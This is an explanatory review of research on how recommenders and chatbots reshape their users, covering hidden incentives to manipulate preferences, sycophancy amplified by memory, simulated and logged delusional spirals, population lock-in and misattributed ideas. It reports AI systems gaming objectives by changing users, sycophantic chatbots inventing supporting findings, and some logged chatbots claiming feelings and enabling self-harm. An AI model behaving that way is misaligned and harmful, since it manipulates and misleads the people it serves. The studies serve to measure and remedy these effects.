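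The recommender affects which of a viewer's interests become extreme and how fast. Jiang and colleagues simulated a viewer with 100 items to choose from and a system that showed five at a time. For about half the items, a click slightly raised the viewer's interest and a refusal lowered it. For the rest, these effects were reversed, and the size of the change varied between items. Four of the five recommenders were designed to favour items the viewer would click, and all four soon concentrated on about five items. With the fifth, which picked items at random, the viewer's interests still drifted towards extremes, but much more slowly.

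When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to a recommender with exact information about the viewer's interests, those interests drifted faster, because the noise led it to items that reinforced interest more strongly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again. A steady supply of new items worked better, provided that the recommender explored them. Even with new items, recommenders that always chose the viewer's current favourites, or the items that changed interest fastest, produced runaway tastes.

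Other assumptions lead to the opposite result. Dean and colleagues collect several models of changing preferences, including one in which viewers get bored. Let $s$ measure how tired a viewer is of cooking videos, starting at 0. Each cooking video changes $s$ to $0.5(s + 1)$, and each other video halves it. If the viewer's enjoyment is $10 - 4s$, four cooking videos in a row score 10, 8, 7 and 6.5. After two other videos, the next cooking video scores about 9.1. A recommender designed to get high scores over several rounds would have to offer variety, and the viewer's tastes would not narrow.

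### Field evidence on recommenders

The simulations show what follows from each assumption, but experiments on real users are needed to tell which assumption is closest to the truth. Recent field experiments mostly measure political attitudes, which are only part of what a recommender might change.

In four experiments published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues built a video site that resembled YouTube and altered YouTube's real recommendations to make them politically balanced or slanted. Among nearly 9,000 participants, the recommendations had only limited effects on policy attitudes, even when strongly slanted. The researchers concluded that those who blame recommendation algorithms for polarisation now bear the burden of proof. But exposure was brief, so the experiments could easily have missed a small effect that builds up over months.

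Other experiments did detect changes. Also in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of the social network X for ten days during an American election campaign. Seeing more posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms made people feel colder towards that party, and seeing fewer made them feel warmer. Each change was about two points on a 100-point scale.

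In a longer experiment on X, reported in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used the site more and became more conservative on some current issues, but not in their party loyalty or their feelings about the two parties. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in their feeds after the switch.

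These results are compatible, since a feed can change some attitudes over several weeks even if a brief session on a video site barely affects them. None of the three experiments isolates a complete loop, in which a changed person trains the recommender and the retrained recommender changes the person further. The experiments support the claim that recommendations can influence people, but they don't show whether that influence grows with each turn of the loop, as it does in Jiang's model when $k$ is positive.

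### Why changing the user can raise a system's score

Suppose a recommender can show one of two kinds of video in each of ten rounds. The user clicks on A 60% of the time, however often it appears. The user clicks on B 50% of the time at first, but each showing raises this by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 90%. Ten rounds of A bring an average of 6 clicks, and ten rounds of B bring 8. A system that maximizes clicks one round at a time shows A. A system scored on all ten rounds does better by showing B and changing the user's taste, whether B is celebrity gossip or a language course.

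Rewarding accurate prediction has a similar effect. In the exercise app example, the model with the lowest error made its users more predictable. A system can also reduce its average error by driving away the users who are hardest to predict.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between whether an incentive is present, whether it is hidden or revealed, and whether the system pursues it. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is hidden if the training method would not lead the system to learn that behaviour, even with unlimited capacity and experience, and revealed if it would. The system pursues the incentive only if it behaves that way. It may not pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data or because another strategy scores higher.

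In one small test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0. In any single round, the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will not vary at all in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the first, for a total of about 1.25. The learner therefore has an incentive to interfere with the first number.

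In the test, the learner did not interfere under ordinary training, which adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of error stayed the same, but many learners now interfered. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had lower errors in later rounds, so the selection step favoured it. In a simulated news recommender, the same method produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests.

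A firm that tests several models on live users and keeps the best one creates the same kind of selection. A longer trial gives changes in the users more time to improve a model's results.

Abram Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores the same problem in a machine that only answers questions. Its makers train it to minimise prediction error, and the characters argue about whether it will favour predictions that make themselves come true. One argument against this is that training fits the machine to past data and does not reward it for changing the future. In the story, however, parts of the machine might come to act like traders in a prediction market, who can profit by bringing about the events they have bet on. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that a real system works this way, but it shows why training a machine to predict accurately does not determine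 what the training will produce.

### Whether the system intends the change

None of this requires an intention to change anyone. The learner in Krueger's first test consists of two adjustable numbers, one for each prediction. It doesn't represent the next round or plan for it. Population-based training can still push one of those numbers above 0.5, much as natural selection can favour a plant whose scent attracts insects.

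To intend to change a user's taste, a system would at least have to represent the user's future taste and choose an output because of its effect on that taste. A recommender comes closer to this if it simulates ten rounds with each kind of video and picks B because the simulated user grows to like it. If exposure to B stopped changing the user, this recommender would switch to A as soon as its simulation included that fact. In the corresponding case, the two-number learner would keep predicting above 0.5 until further training corrected it.

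A recommender can shift its users' tastes by accident while optimizing for immediate clicks, so a change in a system's users is not evidence that the system intended it, or even that training favoured it. The people who run a system may also intend to change its users even if the software contains no representation of that goal.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a short horizon, which means scoring each output only on its immediate result. In the example with two kinds of video, the system then shows A and gains nothing from changing the user's taste. But if B is a language course, the user misses out on something worthwhile. Short-horizon systems can also change people without an incentive to do so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender that maximised immediate engagement.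 It still drew users' preferences towards one spot, though less strongly than a recommender trained for the long term.

It is also hard to ensure that a system has a short horizon. In a second test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner plays against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round and raises it in the next, so a learner set to ignore the future should never cooperate. Some learners cooperated anyway, under both population-based training and Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards.

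Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. For a recommender, this would mean rotating algorithms between groups of users. The technique worked in both small tests but not in the simulated news recommender.

In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a different kind of objective, which keeps the long horizon but leaves out any gains from changing the user's preferences. In the example, the system would score B as though the user's chance of clicking had stayed at 50%. B would then get 5 clicks over ten rounds, fewer than the 6 from A. The designer needs a causal model to estimate what the user would have clicked with unchanged preferences, because nobody observes that directly. The objective also doesn't penalize the system for changing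 preferences as a side effect.

Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive to change people differs from adding an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument.

Carroll and colleagues go further and penalise the change itself. They first train a model on past records to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare those preferences with a set of "safe" ones, and measure how much of the engagement with the recommended items depends on the difference:

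$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\bigl[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\bigr].$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item the user chooses at step $t$, $u_t$ the preferences the recommender has induced, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the safe preferences. If the user's initial preferences count as safe in the example, B brings 8 clicks, compared with the 5 that unchanged preferences would have brought, so $D = 3$. If the designer subtracts $wD$ from the score, A becomes the better choice when the weight $w$ is above two thirds.

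The result depends on which preferences count as safe. Initial preferences are a crude standard, since people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues also use the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. If the user would have come to like B just as much under random recommendations, $D$ is 0 and the penalty disappears. But if a user discovers a lasting love of opera through good recommendations, the penalty may be large. The formula does not measure whether such a taste is the user's own.

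In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse on this measure than the short-horizon one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The simulated users' preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. The method assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to choices. They acknowledge that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice.

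For systems that make forecasts, the remedy is again to reward accuracy only on sealed forecasts that nobody reads. In the version Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017, the system writes every forecast without knowing whether a random process will hide it.

The drawback is that such a forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. In the earlier exercise app example, an accurate forecast of this kind would give gym members a 60% chance of exercising, but 63% would exercise once they read it. The gap could be much larger for a forecast of a bank run. Hiding forecasts also takes data and time. If the designer hides one in a hundred, the system has to make 100 forecasts for every one that counts.

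If the designer rewards the total score over many forecasts, the system can gain by publishing a forecast today that makes people easier to predict in a hidden forecast tomorrow. Scoring hidden forecasts also doesn't work for training a recommender on clicks, because nobody can click on a video that the system hasn't shown them.

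## How a chatbot and its user reshape each other's beliefs

A recommender changes people through what it shows them, while a chatbot also responds to what they say. If the chatbot supports a belief the user voices, the user may state it more firmly, and the chatbot then responds to the firmer statement. The two can drift towards the same conclusion this way without any new evidence.

### How a chatbot comes to model its user

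A chatbot can adapt to a user without retraining. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software gives the language model the entire conversation again at every turn, along with any standing instructions and stored memories. The model then generates text that fits all of this. Six anxious messages about coworkers therefore change the input for the seventh reply, although the network itself stays the same.

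The text of a conversation can reveal things the user never stated. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 queries each on average. Two models then generated descriptions of each student's politics and personality from the conversations. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Both models did better on personality, and they often declined to guess at politics. People tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves, so these ratings may overstate the models' accuracy.

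A slower process, which affects how chatbots treat all users, begins in training. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of sample replies, and people often prefer replies that support what they already think. Dohnány and colleagues argue that this training rewards validation because it feels good in the short term, even when a challenge would have helped the user more. The result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or validate what the user has said, whether or not it is true. A detailed model of the user gives a sycophantic chatbot more of the user's views to agree with.

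### Whether memory makes a chatbot more agreeable

Jain and colleagues tested this with ten accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They rewrote each account so that any student might plausibly have sent it, and asked five models for advice. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with two weeks of a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile based on them. The last two columns show the change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points, from the rate without context.

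| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

In three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the full conversations from which it came. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the increase also did not depend on information about the user. Sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout when the researchers supplied unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length. The researchers built the memory profiles themselves because the interfaces open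 to them did not give access to the memory features of commercial chatbots.

The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how closely a model's explanations of political topics such as immigration or taxes matched their own views. Giving the model their conversations made no significant difference on average. It did improve the match when the model had guessed a student's politics well, by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini with each step up in accuracy. So a chatbot has to model a person's politics before it can slant an explanation towards their views, though it can flatter them without knowing anything about them.

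*PersistBench* isolates the effect of stored beliefs. Each of its 200 test cases on sycophancy pairs a question that calls for a neutral answer with a set of memories, at least one of which records a belief or trait of the user. A model fails a case if any of its three answers defers to the memory. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8%, and the lowest was 59%, for GPT-5.2. Turning memory off reduced failures substantially. These rates don't show how often memory distorts answers in everyday use, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find cases that made other models fail, and they counted a single bad answer out of three as a failure.

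When the software passed on only the memories that closely resembled the question, the average failure rate on the sycophancy cases fell from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. Filtering is difficult because a memory such as "the user distrusts banks" may be useful for one question about money and misleading for the next. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether an assistant can ignore, limit, update or use a memory as the situation requires. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls for trials of filters on what an assistant writes to memory.

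The two studies with results used models from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did better than most of the others, so developers may be able to reduce the problem. The studies show how the user's history changes the chatbot's replies, but not how the replies change the user. Steve Rathje and colleagues tested that second effect in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in 2025. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect.

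### A model of a delusional spiral

If a chatbot and its user each influence the other, the user's beliefs might shift a great deal over a long conversation. Newspapers have reported on people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long exchanges with chatbots. One of them, Allan Brooks, came to believe over some 300 hours that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether this requires any failure of reasoning. They simulated a Bayesian user, one who adjusts her confidence in exact proportion to the strength of the evidence as she understands it.

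She is unsure about one yes-or-no question, for example whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulation the true answer is always yes. She starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion drawn at random from her belief, so if she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks up two findings, such as the result of a study and a report of a child's reaction to a flu jab. Each finding has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
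3. The bot reports one finding. An impartial bot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, and will make something up if necessary.
4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

A finding that favours the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the falsehood is correct (60% against 40%), so each one multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5. A finding that favours the truth divides them by 1.5. If she has heard $n$ more findings for the falsehood than against it, then

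$$\frac{P(\text{false answer})}{P(\text{true answer})} = 1.5^{\,n}.$$

Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood. With a surplus of $n = 11$ validating messages, the odds are about 86 to 1, or 98.9% confidence. With $n = 12$ they are about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, so a surplus of 12 is enough.

The simulations varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, with 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot. They became significantly more common once 10% of replies were sycophantic, and at 100% they occurred in half of all conversations, because a bot that always agrees gives the user no information about the truth, so she is equally likely to become certain of either answer. Under these rules, the first opinion the user voices matches her final conviction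 about three times in four.

### Why random errors do less harm

The sycophantic bot in this simulation also invents findings. To test whether invention alone explained the spirals, Chandra and colleagues compared it with a bot that makes random claims regardless of what the user has said. Random claims also led to spirals, but significantly fewer at every setting above zero. The table, derived from the simulation's rules, shows how likely the next message is to favour the falsehood.

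| Type of reply | After she voices the false opinion | After she voices the true opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Random claim | 50% | 50% |
| Sycophantic, may invent findings | 100% | 0% |
| Sycophantic, true findings only | 64% | 16% |

Random claims push the user toward the truth as often as toward the falsehood, whatever she believes, so most cancel out. Sycophantic replies depend on what she has just said. Suppose half the replies are sycophantic and half impartial. While her confidence in the truth stays above 40%, the next message is more likely to favour the truth. Below 40%, it is more likely to favour the falsehood, which lowers her confidence and makes her more likely to state the false opinion again. With this mix, about 30% of conversations end in a spiral, compared with about 5% when random claims replace the sycophantic replies.

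One early run of bad luck can therefore decide the outcome. The bot would have supported the truth just as readily if she had voiced it, since it isn't steering her toward any particular belief.

### Truthful chatbots and suspicious users

Chandra and colleagues conclude that banning the bot from making things up helps but does not solve the problem, because a selection of true findings can still mislead. A sycophantic bot limited to true findings can choose, from the two it has looked up, the one that better supports the user's opinion. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two supports it 64% of the time, as the table shows, although only 40% of all findings do. If the bot chooses this way in every reply, about 15% of conversations end in a spiral, compared with half when it can invent findings.

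Another remedy is to warn the user. In a further set of simulations, she knows that the bot may be sycophantic, but not how often. She starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the answer to her question together as the conversation goes on. This made spirals much rarer at every setting. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, she could tell from the constant agreement that the bot was sycophantic, and she stopped relying on it.

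With both remedies, spirals were still more common than with an impartial bot whenever at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. The suspicious user did worse with the truthful bot than with the one that invented findings, probably because selective truths are harder to detect statistically.

Someone who understands the bot's strategy can still be misled by it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to an example by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. A judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half of the 60% of defendants it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even knowing exactly how the investigation works.

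The suspicious user's risk of error is limited, however. Someone who starts at 50% and correctly understands how the evidence reaches her will be right at least 99% of the time when she is 99% sure. So when the truth is on one side, she can reach 99% confidence in the other in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she thought possible. The risk can be higher at some of those rates only if it is lower at others. The finding that half of conversations spiral therefore depends on a user who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the bot. For users who understand how the bot behaves, the model predicts a small added risk. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small risk matters when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

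### What the simulation leaves out

To validate the user, the bot needs only the opinion in her last message, because the most validating finding is the same whether she is 51% or 99% confident. A chatbot without memory can therefore set off this kind of spiral. With memory, it can also validate an opinion that she voiced last month and has not mentioned since.

The lack of outside evidence matters more. The simulated user never reads a newspaper or talks to a friend. If she also came across impartial findings of the same strength elsewhere, 60% of them would favour the truth and 40% the falsehood, so it would take five, on average, to offset one validating message. Stronger evidence, such as an error that a mathematician finds in a supposed discovery, could undo a dozen validating messages at once, provided that the user is willing to ask a mathematician.

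The simulated user also treats every message as new, independent evidence. Real chatbots often repeat a point in different words, and an ideal reasoner would give little weight to the repetition. People may discount repetition less carefully, but then the spiral would depend partly on the kind of faulty reasoning the simulation was meant to exclude.

Starting the user at 50% also makes spirals easier. Few people start out thinking there is an even chance that they have overturned physics. If the user initially gave the idea a 1 in 10,000 chance, she would need a surplus of 35 validating messages to reach 99%, and she would hardly ever voice the idea for the bot to validate. Chandra and colleagues report that a higher starting confidence in the truth reduces the number of spirals but doesn't change which conditions are worse. Their model may explain how a suspicion grows, but it doesn't explain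 why someone first takes up a far-fetched idea.

Finally, she always voices an opinion. If someone instead asks for the best arguments on each side, a sycophantic bot has no opinion to agree with, unless it can infer that person's view from earlier conversations or from memory.

### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest observations of real spirals. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. Many of them came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, and journalists referred others. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o.

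The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for what a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing a delusional belief or claiming to be conscious. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. In a check of 560 messages, it matched the majority of three human raters 78% of the time. The raters also disagreed with each other fairly often, because it is hard to tell enthusiasm from delusion.

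Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots described themselves as having feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages and attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Every user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. About half of the logs contained invented scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

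Moore and colleagues also found signs of sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages. Their paper gives the figure as over 70% in one passage and over 80% in another. The category is broad and includes summarising what the user has just said, which accounts for 36.3% of chatbot messages and is often harmless. Without a comparison group of ordinary users, it is impossible to tell how unusual this rate of sycophancy is.

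Some patterns suggest that each side responded to the other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The romance may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in the conversation may also have been more likely to turn romantic.

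One of the 19 users died by suicide. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm in just over half of those cases and encouraged or enabled it in about a tenth.

### Which side keeps a delusion going

*Technological folie à deux* is named after a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány and colleagues propose that something similar happens between chatbots and their users, and call it bidirectional belief amplification. A user voices a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. Because most people give more weight to information that confirms their beliefs, the user grows more confident and states the suspicion more firmly, which then shapes the chatbot's next reply. The researchers expect the effect to be strongest in people who are isolated or who have a condition that leads them to form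 firm beliefs on little evidence.

Researchers illustrated this process with 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the chatbot and the user. Each conversation began with a worker wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. Another copy of the model scored every message for paranoia. More paranoia in a chatbot's message predicted more in the user's next message, and more in a user's message predicted more in the chatbot's reply. The results show that the model adapts to a paranoid partner, but they are weak evidence about people because the "user" was a language model and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

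In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the same two-way influence in the logs of 19 real users, found largely through the same support group. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, an effect that fades over time. The model has separate terms for each side's influence on the other and on itself. The table gives the estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

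| Path of influence | Strength of one message | Turns until it halves | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the largest influence was the chatbot's on itself, since it tended to keep endorsing a delusion once it had done so. This influence was an increase of 1.09 in the log-odds, which roughly triples the odds.

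The simulations by Chandra and colleagues omit this path because their bot responds only to the user's latest opinion. If the estimates are right, eliminating sycophancy would not be enough, because a chatbot that no longer flattered its user might still stay consistent with its earlier flattery. Mehta and colleagues suggest that developers test both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one. Starting a new conversation would break this path in some cases, but a memory system might carry the delusion into the new one.

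The model fitted the logs significantly worse when the chatbot's influence on the user was removed. This shows that chatbot messages help predict what the user says next, but not that they cause it. Some outside event might have affected both, or the user might have been heading towards the delusion anyway, with the chatbot reaching each step slightly sooner. The labelling could also have created some of the pattern. The language model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

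### Cause and prevalence

Everyone in the chat-log studies had been harmed, or believed they had. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Selecting cases this way is reasonable for studying what happens during a spiral, but it gives no information about how many users enter one, or about users who received equally sycophantic replies and dismissed them.

Delusions have long drawn on the technology of the day. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 description of patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients built delusions around radio and television. A chatbot might similarly supply the content of a delusion that would have developed without it. Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers the individual and can agree with the delusion, so this history is a reason to doubt that chatbots cause delusions but does not settle the question.

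Chatbots also have so many users that some are certain to develop psychosis by coincidence. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues put the incidence of psychotic disorders at about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Dohnány and colleagues report that 700 million people use ChatGPT each week. If those users were typical of the people in the review, nearly 190,000 of them would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if chatbots had no effect. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, according to Chandra and colleagues. That count can't establish whether chatbots cause delusions. Chatbots could raise the incidence by a tenth, adding some 19,000 people a year, without anyone noticing from individual reports.

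Clinical records depend less on who comes forward. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, searched psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. Here too, the clinicians judged individual cases without knowing how the patients would have fared without the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom have seen such patients in their own clinics, say that nobody knows how common belief amplification is.

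Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in an experiment, but they could randomly give some users a less sycophantic chatbot, or one without memory, and compare how their beliefs and other users' beliefs develop over several months. The company that runs the chatbot is best placed to do this. For now, the evidence supports only the conclusion that sycophantic replies can make ordinary opinions more extreme after a short conversation, and that in some people who became delusional, the chatbot repeatedly endorsed the delusion. How often the endorsement changed the outcome is unknown.

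### Lock-in across a whole population

The same kind of loop can form between a language model and its users as a group. In 2025, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed the lock-in hypothesis, in which a model learns beliefs from what people write, repeats them to its users, and later learns from text those users wrote under its influence. They suggest that this reduces the diversity of beliefs and may entrench false ones.

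A chatbot could make its users overconfident in a false belief even if it reports their views accurately. Suppose that 51 people each know one fact in favour of the belief and 49 each know one fact against it. Everyone was at 50% confidence before learning their fact, and each fact multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. Together, the hundred facts justify odds of $1.5^2$, or about 69% confidence. A model trained on what these people say then reports the majority view, and each person mistakes the report for another independent fact. After 13 rounds of asking and retraining, even the people who began with a fact against the belief are over 99% sure of it, although the model has only repeated the group's own opinions.

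The model in this example becomes performatively stable, since retraining it on what people now say would produce the same answer. It has no profile of any individual, so switching off personal memory would not help. It would help if people knew where the answer came from and discounted it accordingly, or if developers kept text written under the model's influence out of its training data. New evidence from outside the loop could also correct the belief, though the people who are most certain may no longer look for it.

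Qiu and colleagues supported the hypothesis with simulations that used language models in place of people, and with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In WildChat, the diversity of ideas fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts such drops, since each new version may have learned from text that its predecessors had influenced.

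A new version of a chatbot can also change what people use it for. If it is much better at programming, for example, more people will ask about programming, and the range of ideas in the conversations will narrow even if nobody's beliefs have changed. The mix of users may also have shifted. WildChat is also a poor record of individual users' beliefs, because its conversations average only 2.5 turns per user, as Jain and colleagues note. A stronger test would follow the same people's beliefs across several releases and compare them with those of people who don't use chatbots, although many non-users now read text that chatbots helped to write.

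## Mistaking the system's ideas and judgements for one's own

A user caught in a belief spiral could scroll back through the chat to see whether they or the system first suggested an idea, but people usually rely on memory instead. Someone can remember an idea well and still be wrong about where it came from. When that happens, they can no longer tell their own ideas from the system's.

### How people work out where a thought came from

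Psychologists distinguish remembering an idea (item memory) from remembering where it came from (source memory). The leading theory of source memory is the source monitoring framework, which *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) applies to work with chatbots. According to this theory, people infer an idea's origin from what else they remember about it, such as a voice, a place, a feeling or the effort of thinking it up. A man who remembers struggling with a problem on the train will conclude that the solution was his, but if he remembers a colleague's voice, he will credit the colleague. If the memory is too faint for either, he may go by how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind.

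A chatbot's suggestion leaves few of these clues. It has no face or voice, it fits the user's topic, and the user can paste it into a document and edit it to match the rest of the page. It is also easy to read, and people can mistake that ease for a sign that they produced it themselves.

A user model may weaken the clues further by matching the user's style. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people wrote with an AI assistant, and half received suggestions tailored to a sample of their earlier writing. Tailoring raised their sense of owning the text by about 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, even though the AI's share of the text was five percentage points higher. These ratings measure only a feeling of ownership, and the participants might still have remembered accurately which parts they had written.

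### Memory a week after using a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 adults to propose solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants entered five ideas of one to three keywords each, and later wrote a sentence about each idea. They worked alone on half of the ideas and half of the sentences. For the rest, they used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini and had to copy its output.

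About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the wording. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table gives the estimated accuracies, which also show how often people called an idea their own, because there were only two possible answers.

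| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Idea's source correct | Called the idea their own | Sentence's source correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 62.3% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 20.7% | 89.2% |

When people worked alone throughout, they named an idea's source correctly 92.4% of the time. Accuracy was 55 percentage points lower, at 37.7%, when the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence. It was 28 points lower when the person supplied the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence. The odds of a correct answer were 95% and 86% lower, respectively. Odds can fall much further than accuracy because they are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 92.4% means odds of about 12 to 1, while 37.7% means about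 0.6 to 1.

People who had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea identified its source less accurately than chance (50%) because they usually claimed the idea as their own. They also credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence.

For chatbot ideas that people had put into their own words, average confidence in answers about the source was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and it was hardly any higher for right answers than for wrong ones. At the end, participants overestimated how many sources they had named correctly, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

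### Why mixed work is the hardest to remember

The table suggests that people judged who had the idea partly by who wrote the sentence. Changing who supplied the idea altered the share of "my own" answers by 30 to 43 percentage points. Changing who wrote the sentence altered it by almost as much, 28 to 42 points, even though the writer of a sentence may not have supplied its idea.

The memory test encouraged this shortcut because it showed the sentences without the original keywords. People who recognised their own sentence might remember the effort of composing it, which could make the idea seem like theirs too. If the chatbot had written the sentence, they had less effort to remember, and so less to connect them with the idea. The shortcut gave the right answer when the idea and the sentence had the same source, but the wrong one when one came from the person and the other from the chatbot.

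Zindulka and colleagues recommend keeping the AI's role consistent, since accuracy was higher when the chatbot both came up with the idea and wrote the sentence than when it did only one. But someone who remembered nothing about the idea and always credited it to whoever wrote the sentence would show the same pattern, scoring 100% when the idea and sentence had the same source and 0% when they didn't. The results don't establish that consistent use of a chatbot improves memory.

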